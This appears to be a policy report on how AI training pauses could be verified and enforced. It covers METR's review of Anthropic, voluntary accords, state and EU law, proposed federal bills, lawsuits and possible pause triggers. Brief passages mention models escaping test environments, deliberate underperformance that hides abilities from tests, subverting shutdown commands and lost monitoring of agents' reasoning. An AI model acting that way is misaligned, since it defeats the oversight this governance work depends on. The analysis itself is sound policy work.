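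METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, internal documents, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed range of topics that excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

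Anthropic also disclosed when it finished training three unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists the completion dates, which run from July to September or October. Someone checking a pause would want these dates. However, METR understood that Anthropic uses other codenames internally, and a checker would need those to find the models in a scheduler's log.

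METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which suggests that outsiders can draw firm conclusions from a company's compute records when the company cooperates.

METR was much less certain about the speed-up itself, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A separate estimate from test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, is within both ranges. So even with unusually deep access, METR could not tell from these measurements whether the company had already doubled its pace.

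In the assessment, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Productivity and progress are different things, but a checker who relied only on employees' answers could have badly overestimated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had made a related criticism of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were not detailed enough.

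METR's access was most useful for judging how Anthropic had described its position. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it, but said that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

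METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, five days after METR published and almost four months after the July date. The August report wasn't necessarily dishonest, because the private estimate really was slightly below two. But the episode shows why a checker needs to see the private version, where the company expressed much more doubt than it did in public.

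Readers of METR's report have to take a lot on trust. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

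That defence is reasonable for a report about what makes research faster, but it would be less convincing for a report on a pause. A checker could state that a run stopped on a certain day, that no equivalent run replaced it and that the safeguards passed their tests, without explaining how the company trains its models. The total number of chips might have to stay secret, but percentages would usually be enough.

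### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
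2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the system and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told AI companies to police themselves. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

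None of the four layers mentions pausing. The closest wording, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, requires companies to remedy the problems they find, which they could do without interrupting a training run. The omission is striking because OpenAI's second training pause was still in force on the day of the signing.

The accord could still help with verification, because it covers training as well as deployment and brings in an outside auditor. If a company counted its promise to pause as one of its controls, the auditor would have to assess whether that control worked. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could use those meetings to decide what records a company should keep during a pause.

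### Employees as witnesses

Employees may be the hardest source of evidence for a company to control. Dozens of engineers may work on a large run, and they will notice if it continues under another name. Some may want to speak up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs.

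Employees can be wrong. An engineer may know that one training job stopped without knowing what its chips were used for next, or may mistake a permitted safety test for secret training. A good checker would therefore treat an employee's account as a reason to look at particular records.

Speaking up is also risky for the employee. Rules against punishing whistleblowers often apply only to reports of a crime or a danger that the law recognises. Breaking a voluntary promise to pause may be neither, unless the company has also misled its investors or the government. Anonymity gives little protection when few people know about a training run. A company could reduce the risk by naming an outside evaluator whom any employee may talk to about training, and by stating in writing what employees may share.

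OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October shows why that line needs to be clear. Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were all involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

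The researchers dispute this. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation, wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

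Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the further breach was. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who knew that a supposedly paused run was continuing would now have to guess whether telling METR was part of the job or grounds for dismissal.

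OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo adds another obstacle. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but in a dispute over a pause, Apollo could publish an employee's account only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo had enough access to the records to prove it.

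## How law could enforce a pause

An evaluator who caught a company training during a supposed pause could publish the finding but couldn't stop the run. That would take an order from a court or government, and as of December 2026 hardly any law clearly gives them the power to issue one. California can fine a company for breaking or misdescribing its own safety framework, and New York will soon be able to. The European Union can impose much larger fines, but its strongest orders apply to models already on the market.

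### California's SB 53

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

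The Act does cover unreleased models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but not when it decides to continue training, so a framework without a clause on halting training would satisfy the Act.

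If a company does include a halt clause, the duty to comply makes the clause legally binding. Each violation could cost the company up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the company in the earlier example, which rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, $1 million is five hours' rent. A fine that small won't deter a company that expects to lose weeks of training by pausing, though the publicity might.

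SB 53 gives no one the power to halt a training run. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation. That protection could still help to expose a broken promise, because staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The Act doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

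The legislature took this approach deliberately. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models and created new liability for critical harms.

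### New York's RAISE Act

New York made a similar retreat. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no risk-based ban on releasing models.

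The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now largely copies California's law. It has the same thresholds for compute and revenue, the same duty to comply with a published framework and the same ban on misleading statements. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework.

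One provision looks more like a licence to train. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But the statement covers details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Act doesn't make approval depend on whether the model is safe. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The office can write further reporting rules, so it might one day require companies to report when a model crosses a threshold in training.

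Both state laws could also lose force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that they may conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI, including an executive order from President Trump. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

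Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU has rules that explicitly link continued training to a finding about risk. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that this category includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Under Commitment 4 of its safety chapter, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to continue developing the model, release it or use it.

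This is close to a pause commitment, and it applies even if the company hasn't announced a halt clause of its own. But the company writes the criteria and makes the judgement. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. That report could arrive months after the training run.

The Act is also hard to apply to models that are never sold. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from development. A company that only used its model internally could rely on the exclusion, but if it later sold the model in Europe, it would find it harder to argue that the exclusion covered its conduct during training.

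The European Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. The Act doesn't mention an order to stop training, although the Commission might try to justify one as a measure to reduce risk. A company can decline to sign the Code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

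| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, if connected to New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Unreleased models | Covered, mainly through reports on internal use | Covered in the same way | Covered by the Code; partly excluded by the Act |
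| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Signatories commit to it; the Act's duties apply regardless |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for missing filings | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
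| Power to stop training | None in the Act | None based on a model's risk | None stated explicitly |

### Why a company might promise less

The American laws punish a company for breaking its framework but let it choose what the framework contains. A company that promises to halt at a dangerous threshold takes on a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate measures", so its lawyers will advise it to make the weaker promise.

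A company can also keep its ambitious promises in a document that it doesn't submit for legal purposes. thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes the first as a submission for the law and the second as one "for real". Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI similarly makes its promise to halt training in the Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote for Californian and European rules.

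Keeping the legal filing separate from the voluntary policy leaves a company's strongest promises in the documents that are hardest to enforce, though there can be innocent reasons for doing so. The filing has to cover a fixed list of points, and the company may want a voluntary policy that goes beyond the law and that it can revise quickly. There is also no evidence that SB 53 caused Anthropic to withdraw its pause promise in February 2026, since the company gave other reasons.

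It may not work completely. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the voluntary policies well, so an attorney general could argue that a company must comply with both. The ban on misleading statements is also broader than the duty to comply. It covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced a pause and secretly continued training could therefore break the law even if the announcement was unrelated to its official framework.

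A company can avoid a pause more easily by changing its promise than by breaking it. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could delete a commitment to halt training, restart a run the next day, and publish its reasons four weeks later. A better rule would require notice before a weaker commitment took effect, and would keep the old one in force for any model that had already triggered it. Lawmakers could also stop relying on voluntary promises and require every framework to specify a trigger, the work that must stop, and the evidence needed to resume.

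The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would address part of the problem by having outsiders judge whether a framework is good enough. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would assess whether the company's framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including during internal use. A company that removed its halt clause might fail the assessment.

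The bill would also allow emergency restrictions, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that cautiously welcomes it, notes that the bill's strongest powers depend on a definition of catastrophe much like California's. The emergency power is therefore a last resort, whereas a pause commitment is meant to take effect while there is still time to build safeguards.

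### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, which he called "an early outline". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe.
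3. Outside evaluators would work inside companies, as a METR team already does at Anthropic.
4. A new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before the company used it to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fifth principle would come closest to a legal training pause. A company whose safety work had fallen behind could not continue to more capable models until it caught up, regardless of what it had promised or what its rivals were doing. This principle would also be the hardest to write into law. Legislators would need a measure of capability, a measure of safety, and a rule for how much safety each increase in capability requires. Companies have not agreed on any of these, and OpenAI has not yet published its own standard for Critical models.

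Risk assessments before training would be easier to require. But thezvi asks who would decide whether an assessment was good enough, and worries that any company could game the process if it wanted to. Unless somebody can reject a bad assessment, companies would file the paperwork and train anyway.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The danger is a loop in which each model helps build a better one, faster each time. A compulsory wait delays every turn of the loop, and a faster model can't shorten it.

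Suppose a company needs 60 days to develop a new generation once it can use the previous one for research. AI then makes the research three times as fast, so that a generation takes 20 days. If each generation has to wait before it can help, the company completes this many generations a year:

| Waiting period | 60 days of development | 20 days of development |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 18.3 |
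| 14 days | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.3 |

With a 90-day wait, tripling the speed of research would add less than one generation a year, whereas with no wait it would triple the number of generations. Even instant research would produce only about four generations a year. If each generation needed the previous one's help, it would be impossible to produce a new one every four weeks or so, which is OpenAI's late sign of Critical self-improvement.

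The table overstates the effect, because staff and older models would keep working while the new model was on hold. A wait also isn't a training pause, since the company could keep training any model as long as the newest one didn't help.

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time. In the faster example, a 14-day wait still allows more than ten generations a year, about three times as many as a 90-day wait. The 14-day wait gives people some time to study a new model, but it would do much less than the 90-day wait to contain an acceleration.

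The rule would also need a definition of a new model. If a company improves one model continuously through RL, the wait has no obvious start date, and the company could describe each improvement as a minor update. A law could start a new wait whenever test scores rose by a set amount, but like a capability threshold, this would depend on honest testing. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait, which would help if testers found something worrying in the first 90 days.

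### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. It would also pause all "advanced AI development", including training, until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and review processes, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

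This reverses the order of a company's if-then commitment, under which training continues until somebody finds a dangerous ability. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company would have to wait even if its models had passed every test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a government assessment requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the agency behind it. A badly staffed agency might let risky models through, but under the bill it would prolong the pause instead. That is safer, but it gives opponents of AI a reason to keep the agency weak.

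The bill's definitions are very broad. Superintelligence would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale might qualify, depending on which people and tasks a court used for comparison. The bill would also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity or, as Common Dreams reports, of subverting shutdown commands, an ability that testers can at least measure.

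Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September without releasing its full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear. Neither that bill nor the FRONTIER Act has become law, and Amodei's principles are not yet a bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

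### Objections to giving the government this power

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker reports that he criticised Amodei for writing pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. An official with power over training could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to extract favours. The danger is greater when the rule is vague, because an official enforcing undefined "safety thresholds" can justify almost any decision.

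Supporters of regulation can answer by proposing ordinary legal limits on an agency's power. The law could require the agency to publish its tests, give reasons for an order, and defend the order in court within a fixed number of days. The FRONTIER Act provides for administrative review of emergency restrictions and limited review by judges. These limits wouldn't remove the risk of abuse, and a court might take weeks to correct a bad order. But without such an agency, the same decision is left to a handful of executives, who answer to shareholders rather than voters.

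Le Pogam also argues that rules for frontier labs let the largest companies write the law and shut out everyone else. Reports cited by amuse that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act are some evidence of this influence. But small companies gain from rules that apply only above $500 million or $5 billion in revenue. The more serious worry is that a company that grows past the limit may be unable to find an assessor. If only three firms are qualified and each takes nine months, amuse warns, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. The bill would have a government watchdog check for such a shortage every year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

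Competition with China is the objection that matters most in Washington. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Four 90-day waits add up to 360 days, so the waiting periods could use up that lead within a few model generations if no useful work happened during them. The loss would be smaller because most research would continue. Thezvi adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as chip export controls, and thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

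A domestic law would also remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing its promise, at least where American rivals were concerned. In the earlier two-company example, the total risk fell from 4% to 1% if both paused, but neither could safely pause first. A law would make both pause at once. The AI Futures Project's previous plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* now suggests that it may be good to start domestically.

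Others think Amodei asks for too little. Casar replied to his essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A better-drafted law would not easily settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether companies can make such systems safe in the extra time that a few 90-day waits would give them.

### Lawsuits that ask courts to stop training

While Congress debates, several plaintiffs have asked judges to act under laws written for other purposes. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic,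 Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property, including their computers. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they cite recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and warnings from the companies' executives. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports their claim that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes these executives predict.

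The nonprofits must first show they are entitled to sue. The unfair-practices law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. Persuading a judge to order the halt will probably be harder. The incidents so far caused limited damage. A judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model and when safety had caught up, questions that companies and legislators have struggled to answer. By early December the case was three weeks old, too early for a decision on its merits.

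Florida asked for something narrower. In June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over harms he attributes to ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked the court to bar the company from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

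OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models. It ended that pause three days after the motion, once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, whereas the order Uthmeier wants could last as long as the lawsuit. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the consumer law he cites allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state". Even if he wins, the order may therefore apply only in Florida, and OpenAI could presumably train its models elsewhere.

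In October eight more states sued OpenAI, in separate courts. The states want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to prove that, so the order, if taken literally, would halt that work indefinitely.

These cases could also discourage executives from speaking candidly about dangers. Florida's motion uses warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member as evidence against the company, and the nonprofits use Amodei's warnings the same way. If executives conclude that admitting a danger makes an injunction more likely, the public may hear about fewer dangers. Courts could reduce this problem by giving more weight to a company's actions than to how alarming its warnings were.

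### Whether a broken promise misleads consumers or investors

A company that breaks a promise to pause may face legal claims from people who relied on the promise. The Florida Attorney General already uses this approach for other statements about safety, arguing that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and so violated the state's law on deceptive trade practices. How well the approach would work for a broken promise to pause depends on what the company said and did.

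The easiest company to sue would be one that announced a pause while its training run continued, because the announcement would be a false statement of fact. It would be much harder to sue a company that made a sincere promise and later withdrew it in public, as Anthropic did, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was a lie when the company made it. A company that leaves a promise on its website but quietly ignores it falls between these two cases. A plaintiff could argue that the page was misleading from the day the company stopped intending to comply, but would need internal documents to show when that was.

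Vague language protects companies too. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. A court might well treat that as an opinion about good practice rather than a promise a customer could enforce.

Consumers would also have to show that the promise mattered to them. Somebody who pays for help with spreadsheets probably didn't choose the product because its maker promised to halt training at a Critical threshold. A large business customer might have a better claim if its contract mentioned the safety framework.

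Investors are more likely to care, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November gives them more ways to sue. They would generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misstated something important, and that they lost money when the truth came out. But investors' interests differ from the public's here, because a company that secretly trains through a pause may get its next model sooner, which could raise its share price. Shareholders might lose money only after a leak, a fine or an accident, and by then the training run would probably be over.

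## Pauses agreed between companies or countries

Two rival companies may both be safer if they pause together, even when neither can safely pause first. An agreement makes this possible because each company stops only if the other does. Countries face the same choice, but no court can force them to keep their word.

The parties need a common trigger, since companies that apply different tests will stop at different times. They also have to pause together, because if one company stops in March and its rival in June, the first loses three months, which could be its whole lead. Each party must be able to detect cheating, and all should know beforehand how they will respond to it. AI companies' 2026 proposals are most detailed about the trigger and contain very little about the response.

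### From a pause option to shared limits

In June 2026, less than four months after withdrawing its own promise to pause, Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and AI developers jointly decide to slow or pause dangerous work. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* reports that co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, compared the idea to the international regulation of nuclear weapons. They admitted that AI would be harder to police, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

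Employees took up the idea in July with a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

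Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication. He also relayed a tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. The combined figure was 4%. Jasmine Wang later guessed 8–10%, though the list had grown by then.

The signatories disagree about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. The statement therefore strongly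 suggests that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but it provides little evidence that they want to use it.

In September, Amodei made coordination between companies the second step of his plan to pace AI, after embedded evaluators and before an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies in democracies would set common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, but none proposed a specific limit.

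In November, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* basing the limits for a pause partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To pass the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models.

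The first principle goes further than an ordinary if-then commitment. It would restrict even a perfectly aligned model, because Altman and Brockman think something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

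Most of those details are missing, so a company could endorse the proposal today without changing any training run. Infobae's sceptical opinion piece *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that the proposal has no number, deadline or arbiter, and gives governments no role.

### Competition law

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly might count as such an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they argue the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make AI subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public replies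 that the other three companies' leaders gave to Amodei on the day he published.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety reasons, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs' evidence looks thin, because supporting a rival's essay falls well short of agreeing to a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic also released cheaper models four days after the suit, as Infobae notes, so they were still competing on price. A real agreement would be easier to challenge in court, because the fixed limit and penalty that would make a shared pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made a deal.

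A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts have been more tolerant of industry safety standards, so companies would probably take less legal risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing on how fast to improve them.

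Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Companies could also jointly ask the government to impose a limit, since American law generally protects joint lobbying. The plaintiffs say they don't object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

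Alternatively, each company could adopt the same limit independently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could use individually. This is legally safer than an agreement, but each company could abandon its limit at any time.

### What should trigger a shared pause

A good trigger for a shared pause is one that a distrustful rival can check. The four main candidates have different weaknesses.

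| Trigger | When the parties would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run starts | Better methods reach the same ability with less compute |
| Test results | During or after training | Weak tests or deliberate underperformance hide abilities |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | It misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Time a skilled team would need to reach a dangerous ability | Whenever experts update their estimate | Nobody can measure it directly |

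In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a limit on compute to one based on tests, because inspectors can verify compute and the limit can stop a training run before a dangerous ability appears. They argue that tests can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use tests only to adjust the limit, lowering it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before.

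The limit on training compute would have to fall quickly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's and New York's laws use 10^26 as their threshold, and a pause with the same threshold would not have covered most of those models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic has recommended a legal threshold of 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks its training is more efficient.

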